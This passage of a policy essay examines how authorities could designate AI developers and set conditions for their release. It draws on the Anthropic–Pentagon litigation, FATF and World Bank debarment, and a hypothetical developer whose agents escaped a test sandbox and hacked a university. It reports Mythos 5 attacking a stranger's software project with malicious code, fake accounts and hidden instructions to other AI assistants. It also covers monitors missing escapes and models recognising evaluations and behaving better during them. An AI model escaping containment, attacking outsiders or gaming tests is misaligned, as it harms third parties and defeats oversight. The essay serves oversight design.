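Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, one for each law. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252. Her March order (Lin, 2026) restored the previous situation but left the Pentagon free to lawfully stop using Claude and switch suppliers.

On 27 August she ruled that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary".

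Lin relied heavily on how the Pentagon's explanation had changed. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. After undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and officials had not explained why those tests would miss sabotage. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so their only remaining reason was that they did not trust Anthropic.

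Other government behaviour also fitted badly with a fear of sabotage. The Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March, although it had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In April, while officials were defending the designation in court, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, but she objected to punishing a supplier far beyond the loss of a contract. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

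### The September ruling and the dissent

The second case, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

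This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and it does not mention an adversary. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. One of those episodes, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority considered good intentions irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

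The majority also gave the Pentagon more latitude in choosing a remedy. Anthropic had pointed out that it cannot turn Claude off remotely, but the judges answered that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. They also said Hegseth could make a clean break without first examining every contractor's use of Claude. They found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term and not on its views about regulating AI. They concluded that any mistake in skipping the advance notice was harmless, since Anthropic later got a chance to object and Hegseth rejected its objections on 3 June.

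Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, she concluded that the word covers deliberate, deceptive subversion. She believed Congress did not intend the law for a supplier that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being called a security threat.

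CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from an association of technology companies, raises the same worry, arguing that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spying into a means of coercing suppliers. The association's members sell to the government and so have an interest in a narrow reading, but the concern follows directly from the majority's logic. Almost every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under that logic an official could treat any such refusal as a supply chain risk.

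The two rulings only partly conflict. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the broader law, and according to Bot Mutiny it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. It did not have to defend the president's order or the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which are the hardest measures to explain as protection against a faulty product. The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which affects how Anthropic could get the exclusion lifted. If the D.C. Circuit is right, Anthropic could presumably end it by accepting the term. If Lin is right that officials also resented Anthropic's public statements, accepting the term might not be enough.

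The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. In its petition, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and gives an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive.

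The case was still open in November (Krumins, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Samuel Morse wrote that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the court declines, Anthropic can turn to the Supreme Court. The Pentagon's yearly review of the exclusion would also be due around March 2027.

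### Changes on paper and changes to the product

| Case | Time suspended | Conditions on paper | Changes to the product | Who decides on release | Did the harm recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 4 weeks | Privacy notice, new legal basis, publicity | Age screen, forms for objections and erasure | Data protection authority | False statements about people continued |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 10 weeks | Korean privacy policy, lawful basis for transfers | No more prompts sent to Volcano Engine | Privacy commission | No public evidence either way |
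| Grok, Malaysia | 12 days | None announced | Limits on editing images of real people | Communications regulator | Yes, in tests elsewhere |
| Grok, Indonesia | 22 days | Letter describing the measures | Same limits | Communications ministry | Yes, in tests elsewhere |
| Cruise, California | Never reinstated | Steps not made public | Software for behaviour after a crash | DMV | Driverless service never resumed |
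| Waymo, California | Since 11 November 2026 | Evidence for the DMV | Safe response to work zones and emergency vehicles | DMV | Yes, after the July return |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Since March 2026 | Acceptance of "all lawful uses" | None requested | Pentagon, subject to the courts | No sabotage found |

The developers that resumed service quickly mostly faced conditions they could meet with a web page, a letter or a small change to an app. Some of these changes were useful. An Italian who wants OpenAI to erase her data needs a form to ask for it, and providing one was an improvement. But the changes did less to address the harder problems behind the suspensions, such as a model that invents crimes or produces sexual images on request.

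How quickly a suspension ended also depended on the kind of harm. The Garante could confirm in minutes that a privacy notice existed, whereas a robotaxi may drive for weeks before it meets an unusual road closure. A longer suspension may therefore reflect the time needed to collect evidence about a rare failure. Waymo's return in July shows the danger of returning too soon, since the cars drove well enough for three months and then repeated the mistake.

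Some repeat violations are easier to notice than others. A driverless car in a closed lane is visible to the construction crew and the police, and Waymo has its own recordings. If DeepSeek started passing prompts to another company, its users would see no difference. The lack of reports of a repeat in South Korea is therefore much weaker evidence of success than a year without reported repeats on California's freeways would be.

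In all of these cases, the authority that imposed the restriction also judged whether to lift it, although Anthropic could also go to court. Most of these authorities had to rely at least partly on information from the developer. The Cruise case shows the risk of doing so, and Malaysia's regulator was right not to settle for a promise to handle complaints. Reuters tested Grok with only some photographs and a few dozen requests, so a regulator with a small staff could have run the same check before restoring access.

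Nobody could run a comparable check on Anthropic's exit, because even if an inspector examined Claude and found no hidden sabotage, the Pentagon would still object to the two restrictions.

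## How far does the comparison between countries and AI developers hold?

In 2023, well before the Pentagon designated Anthropic, researchers proposed FATF as a model for governing AI. But they mostly wanted to judge how well countries regulate AI, and a list of countries would work differently from a list of developers.

### What the first proposals borrowed

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help governments adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did. Along with the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping, they named FATF as a precedent because it checks whether governments have good rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. They also noted that many countries outside FATF adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their interest.

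Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a more detailed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, and would probably assess whether a country's regulators achieve a defined set of outcomes, as FATF does with its 11 outcomes. They treat the grey and black lists as FATF's equivalent of withholding a certificate.

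The proposed penalty is much harsher than grey-listing. Certified countries would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law before it could be certified. Enforcement would then be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an ally would first have to change its law. Under FATF, the default is no countermeasures, since a few determined objectors can block a call for them.

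In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start an international governance body and use trade to draw in the rest. FATF also began with a small group of rich countries.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares banks to compute providers, the companies whose data centres developers use to train and run models. These companies could verify who their customers are, record how much computing power each one uses and cut off those that break the rules. The paper also suggests a body like FATF to align countries' rules, and raises the option of selling advanced chips only to countries that comply. But it sees a weakness in the comparison, because most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorism, whereas some may offer lax AI rules to attract investment.

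### Proposals since 2025

More recent proposals have often drawn on nuclear treaties instead. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership to develop AI. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews this plan and others, including a global "pause button" for computing and a conditional safety treaty. FATF could start work using published laws, but these plans, as Ansari describes them, depend on technology that isn't ready. Meters built into chips, for example, would need 18 months to four years of development, then about four more years to spread widely enough.

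Other writers take parts from several institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars use financial standard-setters as precedents, along with bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) draws lessons from other fields but calls for the United Nations to be at the centre. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of that project's two leaders, had also worked on the certification proposal by Trager and his colleagues.

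### Countries or developers?

Suppose Valdora, the invented country, hardly regulates an AI developer based there. Under the certification proposal, Valdora would lose its certificate. The developer could then lose its foreign customers even if its own safety testing was excellent, and it could do little except lobby its government. Honest Valdoran banks are in the same position when FATF lists their country.

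A list of developers would put pressure on the company that can change the model and spare other companies in the same country. But such a list would not be much like FATF's, because FATF judges governments and leaves individual banks to national supervisors. A developer is comparable to a bank, so designating one would be closer to supervising a bank in public.

Trager and colleagues had a practical reason for proposing to certify countries instead of developers. If national regulators deal with the developers, foreign inspectors don't need to enter laboratories, where they could see secrets. States are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and AI secrets would be at least as tempting. FATF inspections carry less of this risk because inspectors ask for laws, statistics and case files, which rarely contain anything worth stealing. The organisation Trager and colleagues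 propose could still monitor companies directly if a government without enough experts asked it to.

### Companies can move or close

Unlike a grey-listed country such as South Sudan, an AI developer can move. It can register in another country, rent data centres there and sell over the internet. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, both developers and compute providers may shift to places with weaker rules.

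How much a developer gains by moving to another country depends on what the designation restricts. Italy's order applied to OpenAI, and South Korea's regulator got DeepSeek to suspend downloads, although neither company had its headquarters in the country that acted. A developer that wants customers in a country has to deal with that country's regulator, wherever the developer is based. Moving helps more against a rule on how developers train models, if the developer can take its staff and find enough chips.

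A company can close, as Cruise's robotaxi business did, whereas a country outlasts a change of government, and the new government inherits the action plan. When an AI developer closes, its engineers and its model can move to a new company that nobody has designated.

### Few developers, and most of them rivals

FATF chooses which of some 200 jurisdictions to grey-list, but only a few developers build the most advanced models. If an authority lists one of half a dozen leading developers, customers will turn to the other five. Those rivals therefore have a direct financial interest in whether the developer is listed and for how long.

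Peer review would be much harder to copy for AI developers. FATF's assessors come from other governments, which have political motives but don't usually stand to gain the assessed country's business. Engineers at rival developers would understand a model's faults better than almost anyone, but they would also profit from finding them.

Each listing would also be more political, because a government may see action against its leading developer as an attack on the country. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might persuade those countries to join, but it would also give them influence over decisions about their own companies. FATF has already had a similar problem, when its members blocked a referral test that would have caught the United States.

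Small numbers also make it harder to learn from experience. Researchers can use the grey list's 120 listings to work out how long a country usually stays on it and notice when one gets unusual treatment. If only three or four developers were listed, nobody could tell whether a long designation was due to a difficult problem or a hostile regulator.

### Would anyone enforce the list?

Banks drop customers in listed countries when the risk of a fine outweighs the revenue. Compute providers have nearly the opposite incentives, because a leading developer is a very valuable customer and a provider risks little by continuing to serve one that has been designated, unless the law punishes it for doing so.

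Some providers also have a stake in the developers they would have to police. Google trains its models in its own data centres, while Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim et al. see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps direct inspections. A 2023 US executive order introduced required reports on large computing clusters, but a new order revoked it in January 2025.

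Compute providers would be powerful enforcers if the law made them act. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back a chip after exporting it. The provider could also restore access soon after a developer's release from the designation, if it still had the computing capacity. Foreign banks are much slower to return to a delisted country.

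A compute provider can't see whether a developer has reformed. It knows how much computing power a customer uses and can often tell whether that customer is training a model. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. The provider would currently need access to a developer's code and data to find out whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The provider could therefore enforce a ban, but someone else would have to decide when to end it.

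There is less evidence about other possible enforcers. American agencies quickly dropped Claude, but they were following an order. A private company that relies on a model may keep using it. Investors matter to a start-up that must raise money every year, but much less to Google, which can pay for AI research from its other profits. An insurer has influence only if the developer or its customers need insurance.

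Civil aviation may therefore be a better model of enforcement than banking. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, American regulators can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. The government enforces the decision itself, so enforcement doesn't depend on whether private companies find it profitable to cooperate.

### Models change quickly, and some can't be recalled

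According to Ansari, the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 40-fold during a typical grey-listing of 32 months, and the model that led to a designation would probably be obsolete before the developer met its conditions for release.

An authority can designate the developer instead of the model, but then its evidence goes out of date as the developer releases new models. Once Valdora makes terrorist financing a crime, the law stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas a safeguard in one model may be weaker in the next because the developer trained that model differently, without anyone deciding to remove it. Developers do have the advantage that they can sometimes fix a fault in weeks, which is faster than most parliaments can change a law.

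FATF can tell a country which laws to pass, but some faults in AI systems have no known fix that an authority could demand. Ho and colleagues say that getting AI systems to behave as intended in unfamiliar situations is an unsolved problem that may get harder. The Italian regulator faced a similar difficulty with ChatGPT's false statements about people. In such cases, an authority can still demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

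This difference is smaller than it appears, because FATF has little evidence that its preferred laws reduce money laundering. FATF's advantage is that governments have agreed on what a country must do, so a country can finish the required steps, whereas a developer that has to make its model "safe" can't know when it has done enough.

The difference is greatest for models whose weights the developer has published. A country that closes a gap in its controls stops criminals from using it, but a developer that corrects a published model cannot stop people from using copies of the old version they have already downloaded. Many people may be able to run these copies, because running a model takes far less computing power than creating one. Theft also puts copies beyond the developer's control, and Trager and colleagues believe that determined governments can steal models. A developer may therefore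 deserve release for its improved conduct while its old model remains as dangerous as before.

### How the World Bank lists and releases firms

The World Bank already keeps a list of companies and sets conditions for getting off it. The Bank lends money for projects such as roads and hospitals, and it bars companies and individuals that commit fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstruction in those projects. Its investigators bring a case, an official decides it, and the accused can appeal to a separate Sanctions Board.

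The World Bank's usual penalty is debarment with conditional release. A company can't win Bank-financed contracts for a minimum period, and then stays barred until it meets the Bank's conditions. The Bank's *Integrity Vice Presidency* page explains that it chose this as its standard sanction partly to encourage rehabilitation. All 28 debarments from the Bank's own cases in the year to June 2025 were of this kind, according to its *Sanctions System Data Companion*. The minimum periods ranged from 15 months to almost five and a half years, with a median of two years.

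The World Bank's conditions for LLC UN&Co are typical of its approach. The company had to remedy the misconduct, set up an effective compliance programme and put it into practice "in a manner satisfactory to the Bank". An integrity compliance officer judges whether a company has done enough. The World Bank's *ICO FAQs* (2023) describe a mentoring scheme in which released companies volunteer to help those still barred.

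In the year to June 2021, the compliance office worked with 118 sanctioned parties and released 30 (World Bank, 2021). The next year it worked with 81 and released 22 (World Bank, 2022). Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026), a law firm's summary of the latest annual report, reports that the office worked with 101 and released 18 in the year to June 2025.

Mayer Brown also reports that 39 percent of the parties sanctioned by the Sanctions Board since it began have been released. That is far below FATF's removal rate of 88 percent. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the Board handled only 162 of the 850 sanctions between mid-2006 and mid-2025, and some of those parties may still be serving their minimum periods. But a company, unlike a country, can look for other work or shut down. Sego Ventures Nigeria Limited became eligible to seek release in June 2013 but remained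 barred because it had not met its conditions.

Even a company that tries to earn release can wait a long time. A state-owned highway company in East Asia and the Pacific got off the list in June 2025 after more than a decade. Mayer Brown presents the case as a sign that early cooperation can speed up release, but its length makes it weak support for that advice.

The Bank has had to solve some problems that FATF never faces. It can extend a sanction to a company's successor, which makes it harder to escape by starting again under a new name. The successor can challenge the extension before the Sanctions Board, and a sanctioned company can challenge the compliance officer's refusal to release it if it thinks the refusal was arbitrary. Such challenges seem to be rare, since the Board decided only six cases outside its regular appeals in ten years, and some of those were other kinds of dispute.

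Other development banks can also adopt the Bank's debarments, and it adopts theirs, including 20 in the year to June 2025. Mayer Brown says that lenders, business partners and buyers treat a debarment as a warning sign even in deals unrelated to development projects. Private companies can therefore react to a list of firms much as banks react to the grey list, even if compute providers prove reluctant to do so.

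The Bank's figures cover sanctions and releases but not repeat offences by released companies, so they don't show that rehabilitation works. The Bank's task is also easier than an AI authority's would be. It can usually hire another road builder, while a government may depend on one of a few advanced models. Methods for preventing bribery are also well established and change slowly. Eastwood reports in *World Bank's Revised Integrity Compliance Guidelines* that in November 2025 the Bank issued its first full update in 15 years to the standards companies must meet for release. An AI authority would need to revise its release standards far more often.

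## What should an AI developer have to show to be released?

The World Bank releases a barred company once its compliance programme works "in a manner satisfactory to the Bank", and California set Cruise much the same standard. A developer held to that standard would have to guess what will satisfy the authority. FATF's action plans are more specific, and their record suggests how to write conditions that a developer can meet only by reducing the risk.

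### Writing the conditions

Every condition should name a weakness that the authority has found. When a joint group adds an item to a non-member's roadmap, FATF's procedures refer the group to the recommendations already in the country's evaluation report. If the two sides later disagree about the wording of a condition, they can check whether the weakness is gone. This rule also makes it harder for the authority to use a designation to extract something unrelated. For example, accepting "all lawful uses" would not have addressed the sabotage of Claude that Pentagon officials said they feared.

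The authority should require results as well as documents, because documents cost less than safeguards and, as FATF has seen in many countries, are easier to finish. Documents still matter, since an inspector can't check whether night staff follow the shutdown plan if nobody has written one. A results condition also needs a pass mark. Without one, the developer can't tell what would be enough, just as Bolivia can't tell how many prosecutions it needs. A developer will look for the easiest way to reach a published number, so the authority should publish the pass mark but keep the test cases secret.

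Only measures in operation should count, as under FATF's rules. Monitoring software that engineers have built but not switched on would earn no credit.

The developer should then have to sustain the results for a set period. FATF asks for "sustained" reform without saying how long. A three-month trial would have missed the failure of Waymo's freeway repair. A developer could also easily get through the period by leaving its agents idle, so the condition should specify a minimum amount of normal work as well as a number of months.

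Finally, the authority should set all the conditions at the start and add more only in response to new facts. FATF judges a country's progress at the end of the observation period by the assessment methodology that applied at the beginning, even if it has since revised the methodology. But it can still add items to a country's list later, as it did with Pakistan. An AI authority should seldom need to do this if it completes its audit before it writes the conditions. A new incident, the discovery of evidence that the developer had concealed, or a much more capable model would justify an addition, but a reviewer's change of mind would not.

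The drawback of a closed list is that problems outside it cannot delay release. FATF had to release Nicaragua despite the country's treatment of charities, which the action plan did not cover. If an AI authority discovers an unrelated problem late, it should open a separate case with its own findings and path to release.

### An agent gets out

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The model also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

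Quillon, an invented developer, has a similar problem. During an internal test, its agents found a route from their closed environment to the internet, used a forgotten password to enter a university's computers and copied research files. Quillon's monitors raised no alarm. When the university phoned nine days later, staff took six hours to stop the agents, and the company waited another three weeks before telling the authority. The authority designates Quillon, completes an audit and publishes six conditions. The table shows a badly written version of each condition beside the version the authority publishes.

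| Weakness | Box-ticking version | Results version | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents could reach the internet | Adopt a containment policy | Nobody can get out of the test environment | Four weeks of attacks by outside specialists, using Quillon's strongest model |
| 2. Agents had passwords they didn't need | Review passwords every quarter | Agents hold only the passwords their task requires | Surprise checks of running agents |
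| 3. Monitors missed the break-out | Buy monitoring software | Monitors catch 95% of escape attempts within ten minutes | 200 attempts that verifiers stage without warning staff |
| 4. The model broke its limits to finish a task | Train the model to respect limits | The model breaks its limits in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 varied trials, plus logs of real work |
| 5. Staff took six hours to stop the agents | Write an emergency plan | Staff on duty stop all agents within 15 minutes | Surprise drills, including at night |
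| 6. Quillon reported the incident late | Appoint an incident officer | Quillon reports every serious incident within 72 hours | Comparison of its reports with its logs and internal messages |

The evidence for the third condition should include staged attempts in which the agent gives an innocent explanation for its actions. When investigating a separate incident, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

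The fourth condition tests what the model does, because its answers to questions are a poor guide to how it will act. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every run. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five other models also often attacked after saying that an attack would do harm, though for some of them the difference between what they said and did depended on how the researchers worded the question. Quillon could therefore show the authority hundreds of transcripts in which its model explains the rules perfectly, even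 if the model would break those rules during a task.

### Quillon's first review

Six months after it publishes the conditions, the authority rates each one on FATF's four-step scale.

| Condition | What verifiers found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Containment | No way out of the main system, but one old test server was still online | Largely addressed |
| 2. Passwords | No unnecessary passwords in 12 surprise checks | Fully addressed |
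| 3. Monitoring | New monitors built but not switched on | Not addressed |
| 4. Behaviour | No breaches in 3,000 trials, but the model often recognised the tests | Partly addressed |
| 5. Shutdown | Under 15 minutes in five drills, 22 minutes in the sixth | Largely addressed |
| 6. Reporting | Four serious incidents in the logs, all reported on time | Fully addressed |

Quillon has a policy, a quarterly review, a software licence, a retrained model, an emergency plan and an incident officer, so it would have fully addressed all six conditions under the box-ticking versions. It has fully addressed only two under the results versions.

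FATF would accept "largely addressed" for every item. That seems reasonable for the shutdown drill but is too lenient for containment. Engineers would consider disconnecting an old server a minor improvement, but an agent could escape through that server if it stayed connected. The authority should say at the start which conditions Quillon must meet in full.

Once Quillon has reached the required rating on all six conditions, it has to maintain those ratings through six months of normal work. A serious lapse restarts the six months for the condition concerned, which gives Quillon a reason to keep the safeguards running after the inspectors have seen them.

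### What 3,000 clean trials prove

The number of trials in the fourth condition is calculated as follows. If the model breaks its limits in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a breach is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent, so after 3,000 clean trials Quillon can claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For any large number n of clean trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

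The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be far below it. But a limit of 1 in 1,000 may not be reassuring. If Quillon's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day, a rate just below the limit would mean nearly 50 breaches a day. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about three million clean trials. The authority has to base the pass mark on the number of tasks and the harm from each breach. When one breach could be disastrous, a test that shows only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 can't replace containment.

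If the model commits a single breach, Quillon would need about 4,750 trials in total to show the same limit on its breach rate. The authority should fix the number of trials beforehand and record every attempt, because a developer that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass by luck. A model that breaks its limits in 1 in 1,000 tasks has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so its chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts is about 51 percent.

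The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the work the model will do. Suppose Quillon writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. If the model tends to behave the same way each time it runs the same scenario, Quillon has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10 percent. After the July incident, the AI Security Institute built an evaluation with 100 different scenarios. Passing each one once would show only that a model fails in fewer than about 3 percent of scenarios of that kind.

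A clean record also applies only to the version of the model that produced it, because further training can unintentionally change whether a model stays within its limits. The authority should therefore say which changes require a new set of trials. Quillon can automate most of the trials, so repeating them for each major update would be much less of a burden than repeating the whole audit.

### When the model recognises the test

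Tests of AI models may show only how the models behave when they know they are being tested, and this problem has been getting worse. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported in 2025 that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Li and colleagues gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the best about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

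Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not their output mentioned being tested. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, takes the more worrying view in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that AI systems typically recognise tests and behave better during them.

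Evaluators have already lost some results because models can recognise tests. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They also thought Claude Opus 5.5 might have done better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often suspected that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

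Suppose Quillon's model recognises 90 percent of its 3,000 clean trials as tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 300 are evidence about how it behaves in real work, and they support a limit of 1 in 100 rather than the 1 in 1,000 that all 3,000 would support. Nobody can be sure which 300 they are, so the authority can't just discard the rest.

Bad behaviour in a test deserves more weight than good behaviour. Mythos 5 called real people simulated while it was attacking them, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An authority that followed this advice would count every breach against Quillon, even if Quillon argued that a breach was harmless because the model believed that nothing in a simulation matters. It would give only partial credit for a clean record, which is why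 the fourth condition is "partly addressed".

Quillon can strengthen its case by building more realistic tests, slipping tests into an agent's ordinary work, or searching the logs of real work for breaches, since the model has less reason to think those tasks are tests. A more direct method, for researchers with access to a model's internal workings, is to adjust the signals that distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented test prompts and real ones differently internally. In 2025, Hua and colleagues adjusted such signals in a model trained to behave differently under test, and it then behaved as it did with real users. That model was built for the experiment, so the method might not work as well on Quillon's. Quillon would also have to give a verifier access to its model's internal workings.

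### Who could check the evidence

Two developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

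The first METR study from this arrangement looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is far more time than the two days FATF's inspectors normally spend in a country before delisting.

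Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep information from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they rested on redacted evidence, but readers can't check those parts.

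Those terms were still better than earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the company's risk reporting. They saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. With deeper access, METR was willing to disagree in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

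OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as saying that they can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring records, depending on the project. METR is to search OpenAI's largest training run of its kind for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an authority deciding whether to release a developer from its designation needs an assessor who reports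 to the authority.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

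Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

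These limits would matter a great deal for Quillon because its agents escaped during internal testing. A verifier who couldn't report on internal models would have to leave out the model that caused the designation. Internal messages are also the best place to look for an incident that Quillon discussed but never reported. The authority needs to see all the evidence, even if Quillon can remove trade secrets from the public version.

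Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before publishing their findings. That is sensible when publication would show hackers a way in. But the verifier should score the test before Quillon fixes anything. Otherwise Quillon could repair each hole as the verifier found it, and the authority would never learn how many there had been.

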